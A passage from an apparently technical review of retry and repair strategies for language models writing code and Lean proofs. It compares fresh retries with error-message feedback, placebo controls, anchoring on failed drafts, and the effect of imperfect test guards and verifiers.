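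A simpler possibility is that StarCoder2 made the same mistake every time, such as returning a message with the wrong wording, and that the test output revealed it. The model solved the other two tasks 60% and 86% of the time, so it could write working programs of similar size. Feedback would still have helped in that case, because fresh retries tend to repeat a systematic mistake that the model can fix after seeing a single error message.

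The figures for this result do not fit together. StarCoder2 averaged 0.84 failed attempts over 50 guarded trials, or 42 in total. If its first attempts had always failed, as they did in the single-attempt trials, there would have been at least 50 failures. If the 17 unsolved trials had each used all four attempts, those trials alone would have produced 68. Either some trials ended early, or first attempts went much better in the guarded trials than in the single-attempt ones, or the table contains an error. The largest gain in the study is therefore weak evidence that error messages can raise a model's success rate from zero.

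Yi-Coder 1.5B and Granite-Code 8B also did much worse than predicted on one task each. Their shortfalls are smaller than Phi4-Mini's, and chance may explain part of them.

### When a failed attempt lowers the odds

Phi4-Mini's result shows a weakness in the bound's assumption. The assumption covers every prompt, including prompts full of failed attempts, so e is the model's chance of success on the worst of them. An engineer who measures a 60% success rate on the original prompt therefore can't assume that e is 0.6.

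In general, the probability that all attempts fail is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_R),

where p₁ is the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second after one failure, and so on. If every p is at least e, the product is no larger than (1 − e)^R and the bound holds. Suppose instead that a model succeeds 60% of the time on a clean prompt and 5% of the time once the prompt contains a failure. Four attempts then all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.95³, or 34%. The model succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 97% for independent attempts.

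More retries do not always solve this problem. If the chance of success halves after each failure, from 60% to 30% to 15% and so on, the probability that every attempt fails never drops below about 20%, even with unlimited attempts. The chance of success is always above zero, but it eventually falls below any positive minimum e.

Thompson calls the bound conservative, arguing that accumulated feedback typically raises the chance of success. When it does, the workflow will do better than the formula predicts. But most of Thompson's results show no such rise, and Phi4-Mini's suggest a fall. Verma's small model also solved fewer tasks when it saw its failed programs than when it started afresh. Fresh retries satisfy the bound's assumption because the prompt never changes. The bound is therefore safest for a wrapper that discards the feedback, even though the design is built around returning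 it.

### Guards that accept wrong programs

The bound also concerns only the probability of passing the guard. If the guard is not sound, retries do not filter out the wrong outputs it accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the guard accepts a right output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among accepted outputs, the share that are right is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

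Suppose a guard accepts every right program and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, 90% of the accepted programs are right, but if it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are. Accepting wrong programs also raises e, the chance that an attempt passes the guard. For the weaker model, e rises from 1% to about 6%, and the limit for the ten-step workflow falls from 687 attempts per step to 113. The workflow then looks more reliable, even though five out of six accepted programs are wrong.

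Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on real code. They drew fresh programs from each model, usually 200 per task on HumanEval, and used the benchmark's original tests as the guard. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which accepted programs were right. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list was accepted even though it turned decimals into whole numbers, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

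The share of these false passes rose almost linearly as models got weaker. Many of the weaker models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, the tests let through enough wrong programs that fewer than 90% of the accepted ones were correct.

False passes also became more frequent as the number of attempts grew, because the tasks left after the first few attempts are hard ones on which wrong programs happen to pass more often. To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and counted zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. In their theoretical model, almost none of the language models were worth using with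 a penalty of 10.

Errors of this kind add up over a workflow, as Liu, Wang and colleagues show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). If r is the highest chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and a is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong, then K steps all finish correctly with probability at least

[(1 − r^R) × (1 − a)]^K.

More attempts bring the first factor close to 1 but leave the second unchanged. With ten steps and an error rate of 1% among accepted results, the guarantee cannot exceed about 90%, whatever the retry limit. A guarantee of 99% requires an error rate below 0.1%. With a good enough checker, the number of attempts can be modest. In one example by Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. The task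 then succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a system that can correct earlier mistakes may do better. The guarantee also assumes that rejected attempts do not change the odds of later ones, so it does not cover the kind of feedback Thompson uses.

A low retry limit keeps the loss small when a guard accepts some wrong outputs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, with N fresh attempts, accepting wrong outputs lowers the success rate by at most N × f, where f is the share of wrong outputs the guard accepts, averaged over tasks. With four attempts and a guard that accepts 1% of wrong programs, the loss is at most four percentage points. With hundreds of attempts, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing, and the success rate approaches a ceiling determined by the guard.

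### Tests written by the model itself

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, which are often unavailable for new software. In Thompson's second experiment, one of three Qwen2.5-Coder models first wrote tests from a description of the program, and the guard checked only that the tests were valid Python. The same model then wrote a program that had to pass those tests. The experiment covered six tasks, with 50 trials for each model and task.

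| Model | Stack | Queue | Calculator | Cache | Template | Password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 88% | 98% | 84% | 66% | 68% | 14% |
| 7B | 94% | 98% | 78% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 3B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

In the first experiment, which used tests written by people, the 7B and 3B models both reached 100% on the password validator. Both scored zero when they wrote their own tests. The task descriptions may have differed somewhat, but Thompson examined the failures and found that the tests often checked for the wrong thing. For example, when a password broke several rules, a test might require the error messages in the wrong order. A correct program then failed, and the wrapper returned an error message that accurately reported the failure but could only lead the model away from the correct program. The model kept trying until it ran out of attempts.

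The high scores are also uncertain because they show only that a program passed tests written by the same model. If the model misunderstood the task in the same way both times, the guard would accept an incorrect program. Thompson recommends that a person approve the tests before the second step begins.

Stroebl and colleagues (2024) considered wrongful rejections less of a problem, since a system can keep sampling until a right answer gets through. They noted that a verifier might reject every right answer to a problem, but were unsure whether this happened in practice. It does happen with model-written verifiers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested such verifiers on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Between 88% and 96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every output for their task. In one batch of 222 verifiers, about a third rejected every output.

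For a task with such a verifier, e is zero even if the model solves the task every time, so raising the retry limit doesn't help. A log of repeated failures looks the same whether the model or the guard is at fault, which is a reason for a wrapper to replace the tests after several failures, or to try them on a known correct program first. Thompson describes a version of the second check for old software that lacks tests, in which the wrapper keeps a new test only if the existing program passes it.

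Wrongful rejections can do harm even when they are fairly rare. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's answers as wrong, and the model answered those questions again. The detector was right about 473 of them, or 88%. The retries corrected 58 of these wrong answers (12%), but they also replaced 50 of the 67 right answers (75%) with wrong ones, for a net gain of eight. At those rates, retries help only if more than 86% of the flags are correct, so the detector was barely accurate enough. A model that corrected more of its errors could benefit from a less accurate detector, so weaker models need more accurate ones.

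## Small code models: repair against a fresh attempt

Thompson's study had no fresh-retry control, so its results could be compared only with a formula's prediction. In July 2026, Verma ran that control on coding models of similar size, along with placebo feedback, and found that fresh retries did at least as well as repair. İşcan had run a related experiment a month earlier and reached a partly different conclusion about whether the error message helps. The two studies suggest that a small model's main problem in a retry loop may be seeing its own failed program rather than trouble understanding the error.

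### Four kinds of retry

Verma's experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder also covered the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, again with up to eight retries per failed task. The tasks came from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, and all conditions started from the same first attempts. The prompt for a fresh retry contained only the task. The placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. Test output added an input on which the program failed, with the expected and actual return values. A further condition, reflection, added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

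The difference between fresh retries and the placebo measures the effect of seeing the failed program, and the difference between the placebo and test output measures the effect of the information in the message. The last step isolates the effect of the written diagnosis.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh retry | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
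| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Retrying with test output raised the score of the smallest model, at 1.5B, by 12.2 points, which was 6.1 points less than fresh retries did. The whole difference comes from showing the model its failed program. Doing so lowered scores by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B, both statistically significant, and by about two points at 7B, which chance could explain. Adding the test output then made no difference at 1.5B and raised scores by 2.6 points at 3B and 0.8 at 7B, but neither gain was significant.

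The test output came from the same tests that Verma used for scoring. Any unfair advantage from this would have gone to the conditions that showed the output, so their failure to beat fresh retries is more convincing.

Reflection scored highest at 7B, but it beat fresh retries by only three tasks, and the model wrote 2.5 times as many tokens. At 1.5B, the model wrote 5.5 times as many tokens with reflection and scored lower. In every condition, about half of the possible gain came within the first two retries, so Verma recommends stopping at around two.

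### Measuring anchoring

Verma measured anchoring by comparing the code of consecutive attempts. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much text two programs share in the same order. For example, two 200-character programs that share 190 characters in the same order would score 0.95. Verma counted pairs that scored above 0.95 as near-identical.

When the prompt contained the failed program, 33–68% of retries were near-identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh retries. Average similarity to the previous attempt was also 0.30 to 0.38 higher.

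Copying hurts because an unchanged program fails the same tests again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task with each fresh attempt. At least one of eight fresh attempts will succeed 57% of the time. If four of the eight repeat a failed program instead and the other four are as good as fresh attempts, the chance of success falls to 34%.

But near-identical retries are not always wasted, because a correct repair may change a single character, such as "<" to ">", and have the same similarity score as a useless edit. The score shows that the models stayed close to their failed programs, but the evidence that this hurt them is their lower success rates.

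Reflection offers some further support. It lowered similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with test output alone, and at 3B and 7B it did best among the conditions that showed the failed program. But lower similarity did not always come with more success. The placebo produced slightly less similarity than test output at all three sizes but never a higher success rate.

### Checking other explanations

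Small models may simply handle long prompts badly. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. Success rates changed by no more than chance would explain, and the analysis ruled out effects larger than about 3.5 points. This makes prompt length a less likely cause, but the test differed from a retry because the examples were correct programs and came before the first attempt. A closer control would give the model a retry prompt containing a failed attempt it didn't write, as Li and Li did in Lean theorem proving to separate the effect of the error message from that of the failed proof.

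The models also ran in a compressed form, with weights rounded to about four bits each, which can make a model worse at using its prompt. Verma repeated the experiment at 1.5B without compression. Retries that used test output scored 6.3 points lower than fresh retries, almost the same gap as before.

The problem also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, which a different company trained on different data, so it isn't peculiar to Qwen models. With 1.3 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder scored 13.8 points lower with the placebo than with fresh retries, and 11.4 points lower with test output. With 6.7 billion, the gaps were 4.5 points for the placebo and 2.9 for test output, though the 2.9-point gap could be due to chance.

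### Better first attempts or better comprehension

Repair catches up with fresh retries as the models get larger. Arimbur saw a similar trend and attributed it to more capable models understanding error messages better, until the information in a message helps more than the variety of fresh attempts. A capability threshold for using feedback would produce this pattern.

Verma's rival explanation is that larger models lose less from repair because their first attempts are better. Models of every size stayed about equally close to their failed programs. But a stronger model's failed program is probably nearer to a correct one, so staying close to it does less harm. Repair can then match a fresh attempt even if the model learns nothing from the feedback.

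The placebo helps separate these explanations. If larger models understand feedback better, the advantage of test output over the placebo should grow with model size, whereas if their first attempts are better, the placebo should catch up with fresh retries. Verma's results fit the second explanation better. The placebo trailed fresh retries by 6.1 points at 1.5B but only about two at 7B, while the advantage of test output over the placebo stayed small.

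To support this reading, Verma reports a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt success and the placebo's deficit across all six configurations. The last column below divides the deficit by the share of tasks the model failed on its first attempt.

| Model | First-attempt success | Placebo's deficit | Deficit as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17% |
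| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 7% |

Verma warns that six unevenly spaced points cannot establish a law, and two of the six are the same model. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks at first has fewer tasks on which repair can do worse than a fresh attempt. Measuring the deficit as a share of failures lowers the correlation to about 0.59. By this measure, the weakest model lost no more than Qwen 3B did, and only the two largest models clearly lost less.

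First-attempt success also measures the quality of the failed programs only indirectly, and the explanation depends on that quality. A model could solve many tasks and still be far from correct on the rest.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving different models wrong drafts from the same source. They took the drafts from strong open models and told each tested model to check the draft before answering. On a set of Game of 24 puzzles, six models solved 75–80% without a draft. With one wrong draft in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B fell to 57%, GPT-OSS-20B to 42% and Qwen3-8B to 33%.

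These models were about equally good at the puzzle and their drafts came from the same pool, so the quality of first attempts cannot explain why one lost 20 points and another 43. Models seem to differ in how well they can set a wrong draft aside, an ability neither explanation includes. On this puzzle the larger model in each family lost less, but this did not hold on every task, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that size alone does little to solve the problem.

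Performance usually dropped even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, so failure to notice the error was not the whole problem. Cheng and colleagues also measured anchoring independently of wording, by representing each arithmetic expression as a tree and counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it than answers written without one. The strongest models were affected much less. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on competition mathematics when shown one wrong draft.

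### Tasks that eight attempts had failed

İşcan studied harder cases and found that the content of the feedback did matter. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. The tasks came from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. İşcan kept only model-task pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed, and used 290 of them in the main experiment. Each model got four new attempts per condition at temperature 0.8. A solution had to pass the ordinary tests and a further set whose contents never appeared in a prompt.

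| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 26 |
| The failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The failed tests alone | 15 |
| The failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| The failed program alone | 8 |

The prompts with a failed program also included an instruction to write a corrected, different solution. Of the 290 pairs, 22 had a solution only with the real results and seven only with the placebo. If the real results were no more useful than the placebo, a split this favourable to the real results would occur about 0.4% of the time.

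The information therefore seems to have helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed program. Repair with test results and fresh retries each solved 26 tasks, with just six in common. At such low success rates, two runs of fresh retries could also solve mostly different tasks by chance, so the small overlap doesn't show that the two methods suit different tasks.

İşcan also checked whether the instruction to write a different solution had caused the harm. With that instruction but no failed program, the models solved 23, close to the 26 from fresh retries. The failed program was a more likely cause, although it also made the prompt much longer, which could itself have caused the harm. İşcan proposes anchoring as an explanation but did not measure how similar the attempts were.

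The prompt with only the failed tests contained no code, so anchoring on code cannot explain why it produced only 15 solutions. The difference from fresh retries may be chance, or a list of errors from a program that was not in the prompt may have confused the models.

Later comparisons gave little support for the benefit of real test results over the placebo. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the placebo produced two more solutions than the real results. In a later experiment on 69 pairs, the real results produced only one more than the placebo. Li and Li report that a further study by İşcan also found no confirmed advantage from feedback content.

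### Why the two studies disagree

İşcan's and Verma's results conflict less than they seem to. In İşcan's main experiment, retries with real test results solved 15 more pairs than retries with the placebo, or 5% of the failures. If Verma's smallest model also solved an extra 5% of its failures, it would gain about eight of the 378 tasks, or two percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in an experiment of that size.

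Verma's results also lean slightly in the same direction. Test output beat the placebo in five of the six configurations, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, and tied in the other. This is weak evidence, because no single difference was significant and the configurations share the same tasks. Still, the results are more consistent with a small benefit than one would expect from Verma's conclusion that the information added "nothing measurable."

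The difference in placebos doesn't explain the disagreement. Verma's placebo most resembles İşcan's condition with the failed program alone. Real test results beat that condition by 26 to 8, an even larger margin than they had over the generic advice.

The choice of tasks is a more plausible cause. Verma retried every task that a model had failed once, including many that a second try would solve anyway. İşcan's tasks had already defeated eight attempts, so another fresh attempt was less likely to succeed and information about the error could help more. İşcan's prompts also could include up to six failed tests and always showed the program that had passed the most tests so far, so the model probably had a better draft to work from and more information about it. Neither author varied these features, so their effects remain uncertain.

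Despite these differences, both studies found that showing a model its failed program without useful information made its results worse. Repair did not clearly beat fresh retries in either study.

### How close the failed program is to working

İşcan's data allow a more direct check of Verma's idea that anchoring does less harm when the failed program is better. In 159 of the 290 pairs, the best earlier program had passed none of the ordinary tests, and fresh retries solved eight more of these than repair with test results did. In another 109 pairs, the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the tests, and repair solved ten more of these than fresh retries did.

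We would expect this pattern if it is better to repair a nearly correct draft but discard a bad one. But İşcan found it by dividing the data after the experiment, and some division may show a large difference by chance. The later experiment on 69 pairs tested the pattern using only drafts that had passed at least a third of the tests. Repair solved six more than fresh retries did, which was suggestive but not statistically significant.

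In the same test, real results beat the placebo by only one pair. Any advantage repair had there seems to have come mostly from the draft, not the message. A wrapper might therefore do better by repairing programs that pass some tests and starting over when a program passes none, but this is still a hypothesis.

### The baseline behind a favourable result

McAndrews reached a more favourable conclusion about models with one to three billion parameters, finding that a pipeline of small models works because of feedback from running the code. Allowing up to three repairs raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 59.9% to 67.0% on MBPP. These gains are averages over five runs and are much larger than the variation between runs.

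However, the baseline was a single attempt, and every condition in Verma's experiment also beat a single attempt. McAndrews ran no fresh retries and no placebo for the code tasks. The only pipelines without execution feedback worked on text tasks, so they cannot show what the error messages contributed to the code.

Qwen2.5-Coder 3B appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. In McAndrews's experiment, it rose from 69.2% to 71.9% on MBPP with up to three repairs. In Verma's, it gained 18 points on MBPP+ from eight fresh retries, with about half of the gain coming within the first two. The tests and temperatures differed, but there is no sign here that the repairs achieved more than fresh attempts would have.

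Much of the repair loop's value came from stopping when a program passed, which fresh retries do too. McAndrews also had the models revise every program, including those that had passed. In one run, Llama broke 33 of its 76 correct programs (43%), and Qwen2.5-Coder broke 19 of 132 (14%). When forced to revise everything, Llama broke more programs than it fixed in every round.

### Anchoring in larger code models

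The deficit in Verma's data had almost disappeared at 7B, so repair might overtake fresh retries in larger models. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, tested four general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first ran an ordinary repair loop on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks involving many software libraries. Across the models, 1,014 cases still ended in a wrong answer after five repairs. In those cases, the model had returned the program unchanged in 28% of its repairs. This rate comes from failures alone, so it probably overstates how often the models copied in general.

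Adnan and Kuhn then gave the models six more attempts at each case. One method used fresh attempts, and the other started a new repair loop with an execution trace, which is a copy of the failed program with the values of its variables written beside each line. Fresh attempts solved 227 cases and the loop with traces solved 299. The difference grew with model size, from 9 more cases solved out of 320 at 7B to 24 more out of 214 at 72B.

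The comprehension explanation predicts a growing lead, but the lead grew mainly because fresh attempts succeeded less often. Their success rate fell from 26% of cases at 7B to 16% at 72B, while the rate with traces stayed between 27% and 33%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program even when it starts afresh. The cases that larger models left unsolved were also harder, so a steady success rate with traces could still mean that these models used the traces better.

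The traces may also have helped by making the models change something, since the share of identical programs fell from 28% to 8%. Adnan and Kuhn did not include a placebo trace with values from an unrelated run, which would have shown whether the actual values mattered. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems more often require finding the right algorithm, fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 remaining cases and the loop with traces solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

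## Lean theorem proving: separating the error message from the failed proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its compiler either accepts a proof or returns error messages, such as "unsolved goals" or "unknown identifier". An accepted proof establishes the whole theorem, provided Lean's core and axioms are sound, whereas code can pass a test suite and still be wrong. Experiments in Lean therefore avoid most of the false passes that complicate results on code.

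The wrapper can still let unfinished proofs through. Lean allows the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step and only prints a warning. Li and Li's software at first missed some of these warnings and counted 224 unfinished proofs as successes. Most came from prompts without a failed proof, so the mistake made fresh retries look better than they were. Li and Li corrected the results and rechecked all 7,217 remaining successes in Lean, and every one passed.

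### One failed proof, many prompts

Li and Li used Lean to measure what each part of a repair prompt contributes. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model run with reasoning off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised for Lean proofs. They selected 167 hard problems for Qwen from MiniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems written in Lean, and used 137 of those 167 for DeepSeek-Prover.

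For each model and problem, the experiment used a single failed proof and its error message, so no prompt had the advantage of a better draft. The prompts were built from different combinations of parts. The model wrote four proofs from each prompt, and a problem counted as solved if at least one passed.

Two controls went beyond those in the studies of small code models. One was a placebo, a real error message from another problem, either random or matched to the correct message. The other replaced the model's failed proof with a failed proof of a different theorem. Every prompt in the table contained the theorem and the instruction "Produce a correct, complete proof." All prompts except the first also stated that an earlier attempt had failed.

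| What else the prompt contained | Qwen, out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure only | 33 | 35 |
| The model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its correct error | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and a matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| The correct error without the proof | 41 | 30 |
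| A matched wrong error without the proof | 47 | 32 |

Thirty problems in both sets use notation that the installed version of Lean's mathematics library no longer supported, so no prompt could succeed on them. Without these problems, the differences grow by about a fifth and the conclusions stay the same.

### Two opposing effects

Showing a model its own failed proof clearly hurt its results. Compared with the notice of failure alone, it cut Qwen's total from 33 to 18 and DeepSeek-Prover's from 35 to 14. A failed proof of a different theorem did not cause a similar drop, so the harm came from the model's own attempt at the same theorem rather than from a longer prompt or the presence of bad Lean code.

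Both models often copied their failed proof when the prompt included it. Qwen returned exactly the same proof 16.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-Prover did so 60.8% of the time. When the prompt contained another theorem's proof instead, these rates were only 0.6% and 1.6%.

A rough calculation suggests that copying matters more for DeepSeek-Prover than for Qwen. When DeepSeek-Prover was told only that its proof had failed, 92 of its 548 new proofs passed, compared with 25 when it saw the failed proof. If 61% of the attempts made after seeing the failed proof were useless copies and the rest passed at the same rate as without it, about 36 would have passed, so copying could account for most of the loss. For Qwen, the number of passing proofs fell from 81 of 668 to 36, while the same calculation predicts 68. Exact copying therefore explains little of Qwen's loss, although the model could have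 stayed close to its failed proof without copying it exactly. Li and Li caution that they have not shown copying to be the cause.

Adding the correct error message raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40. A matched wrong error raised it to 27, so perhaps nine of the 22 extra problems came from having any error message and the other 13 from having the right one. The correct message cancelled most of the harm of seeing the failed proof, but repair still solved five fewer problems than fresh retries, a difference that could be chance. For DeepSeek-Prover, the correct message cancelled none of the harm.

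Without the failed proof, correct error messages were no better than wrong ones for either model. In a larger sample from Qwen, the advantage of correct messages over random wrong ones was 1.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 5.6). This is unsurprising, because an error message refers to lines and names in a proof that the model cannot see. İşcan's code models likewise gained nothing from a list of failed tests without the program.

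The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Qwen solved 45 problems when given the theorem with an instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, but only 15 without the instruction. Had Li and Li included the instruction only in repair prompts, repair would have appeared much better than fresh retries, with 40 problems solved against 15. The benefit of the error message also depended on the instruction. Without it, adding the correct error to the failed proof raised Qwen's total only from 23 to 28.

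### Obsolete syntax and renamed lemmas

Qwen's recovery came mostly from proofs written in the syntax of Lean 3, much of which changed in Lean 4, the current version. For example, Lean 3 puts a proof between "begin" and "end", while Lean 4 starts it with "by". Fifty of Qwen's fixed failed proofs used the old syntax, which Lean 4 rejects.

| What Qwen saw | Failed proof in Lean 3 syntax (50) | Other failed proofs (117) |
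|---|---|---|
| Fresh retry | 31 | 14 |
| The failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| The failed proof and a matched wrong error | 15 | 12 |
| The failed proof and its correct error | 25 | 15 |

Of the 22 problems that Qwen recovered, 17 were in the Lean 3 group. These problems were easier, and Qwen could often solve them if it wrote in the right version of Lean. But seeing a Lean 3 proof in the prompt made it more likely to use the old syntax. It used "begin" in 73.5% of its new proofs after seeing such a proof, compared with 32.5% after seeing only the notice of failure. So Qwen could repeat the main fault of its failed proof, the Lean 3 syntax, without copying the whole text.

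The compiler usually reported "begin" as an unknown identifier, which is almost all a model that knows both Lean 3 and Lean 4 needs to identify the problem. In one successful repair, Qwen kept the sequence of claims from the failed proof and changed the block words and separators to Lean 4 syntax. As with name errors in Python, the message pointed to a local fault with a familiar fix. On the other 117 problems, the gain from 10 to 15 was small enough to be due to chance. Li and Li divided the problems this way after seeing the results. Lean 3 proofs were also more common in their set than among Qwen's current failures, so the size of the recovery depends partly on how they chose the failed proofs.

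DeepSeek-Prover had a different problem with unknown identifiers. In all 18 cases where the error for its failed proof contained one, the name had been valid in a 2024 version of the mathematics library, but the maintainers had since changed it. For example, the model used the lemma "add_right_neg", which is now "add_neg_cancel". The error message identifies the old name as unknown but does not include the new one. When the prompt contained the failed proof and the correct error, the model reused the rejected name in 94% of its attempts on these problems.

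The same type of message can thus be nearly sufficient for one model and nearly useless for another, depending on whether the model knows the new name. If there is a capability threshold, it depends on specific knowledge as well as general debugging skill. A message that included the new name would test this explanation, but Li and Li did not try one.

### Sixty-four attempts

A single repair could understate the value of feedback, since a model may need several rounds to fix its errors. Li and Li therefore ran loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems for each model, with ten runs per problem in each repair condition. The prompt included as many recent failures as would fit, typically about seven for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover once the history was full.

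| What the prompt kept from earlier attempts | Qwen solved | DeepSeek-Prover solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retries) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and correct errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Correct errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong errors only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

The results mostly matched those from the single repairs. When the prompt contained failed proofs, correct error messages roughly doubled Qwen's success, and wrong ones did not help. Obsolete syntax explains little of this benefit, because Lean 3 errors made up less than 1% of the failures in these histories. This result is therefore better evidence than the single repairs that Qwen can use a range of Lean errors.

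Even so, Qwen's repair loop finished 18.3 points behind fresh retries, although after four attempts it had solved 25.5% against their 23.8%. In the loop with correct error messages, about two-thirds of the attempts after the first exactly repeated an earlier proof from the same run. Long, unsuccessful runs count more heavily in that rate, but the repetition may explain why additional rounds achieved so little.

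With only 11 problems, the uncertainty is large: the 95% interval for Qwen's 18.3-point deficit runs from 41.8 points behind to 5.3 points ahead, so repair might have no real disadvantage. Running one problem ten times does not remove this uncertainty, because it shows little about how the model would do on other problems. Even on the same Qwen problems, an earlier set of fresh attempts gave 67.1% instead of 62.8%, mainly because of three problems that the model almost never solved. DeepSeek-Prover's deficit of 50.7 points is much clearer, with an interval from 34.5 to 66.4. DeepSeek-Prover also scored higher with wrong errors than with correct ones, but this is probably not a real benefit, since the difference was not significant in one of the two statistical tests.

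Fresh retries lead by more when token budgets are equal, because each repair prompt includes the history of earlier attempts. With 200,000 tokens per run, counting both prompts and outputs, repair was 25.9 points behind for Qwen and 73.5 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover. The Qwen result was significant under one of the two statistical tests but not the other. Repair also had no advantage when only generated tokens were counted. Qwen's repair loop was level with fresh retries at a budget of 20,000, and DeepSeek-Prover's was 28.2 points behind at 5,000.

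### Why the two models are hard to compare

Li and Li warn that their experiments cannot support the conclusion that Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, is above a threshold for using Lean errors and DeepSeek-Prover, with 7 billion, is below it. The models repaired different failed proofs, had somewhat different prompts, and shared only two problems in the long runs. DeepSeek-Prover's developers had also evaluated it with an older version of Lean and its library, so its poor response to errors may partly reflect outdated knowledge.

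The choice of problems does not seem to explain the whole difference between the models. On the 137 problems that both attempted in the single-repair experiment, adding the correct error to the failed proof raised Qwen's success by 9.5 points and changed DeepSeek-Prover's by −1.5. But each model was repairing its own failed proof, so the proofs differed even on the same problems, and DeepSeek-Prover may get a small benefit that the experiment could not detect. Comparing one general-purpose model with one specialist also cannot establish a difference between the two classes.

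### Provers trained to revise proofs

Li and Li did not train either model in these experiments to repair proofs. Developers of Lean provers often do train models for this. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to write proofs and revise them using Lean's errors, partly with reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts per problem, revision raised the larger model's score on MiniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4% and the smaller one's from 84.6% to 86.7%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the larger model solved 57 problems with revision and 43 without it.

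However, each attempt with revision could include a first proof and two corrections, so 32 attempts meant up to 96 proofs. The paper's results for larger numbers of fresh attempts allow a fairer comparison on MiniF2F:

| Model | 32 attempts with revision | 64 fresh attempts | 128 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 90.4% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| 8B | 86.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |

Most of the two-point gain therefore disappears when fresh attempts get a similar number of proofs. Lin and colleagues do not report enough fresh attempts on PutnamBench to make this comparison.

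Their evidence is stronger for longer revision. When they allowed five corrections and a longer prompt, the 32B model reached 92.7% with at most 192 proofs per problem. Fresh attempts reached 91.0% with 256 proofs, a difference of only about four of the 244 problems, but even with 8,192 proofs they reached only 92.2%. Removing the error messages lowered the score significantly. That comparison may exaggerate the messages' value, because the model had learned to expect them and the prompt was unfamiliar without them. Replacing the messages with wrong ones would have been a better control.

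Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained the 32B Goedel model further and compared revision directly with fresh attempts. For each attempt, their basic search picks at random from the original problem and all earlier failed proofs. The model writes a fresh proof if the problem is picked and otherwise revises the chosen proof. With 64 attempts, this gives about five fresh proofs and 59 revisions on average. A revision prompt contains only the chosen proof, with each error message inserted at the line where the error occurred.

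| Goedel model and method, 64 attempts | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench, out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
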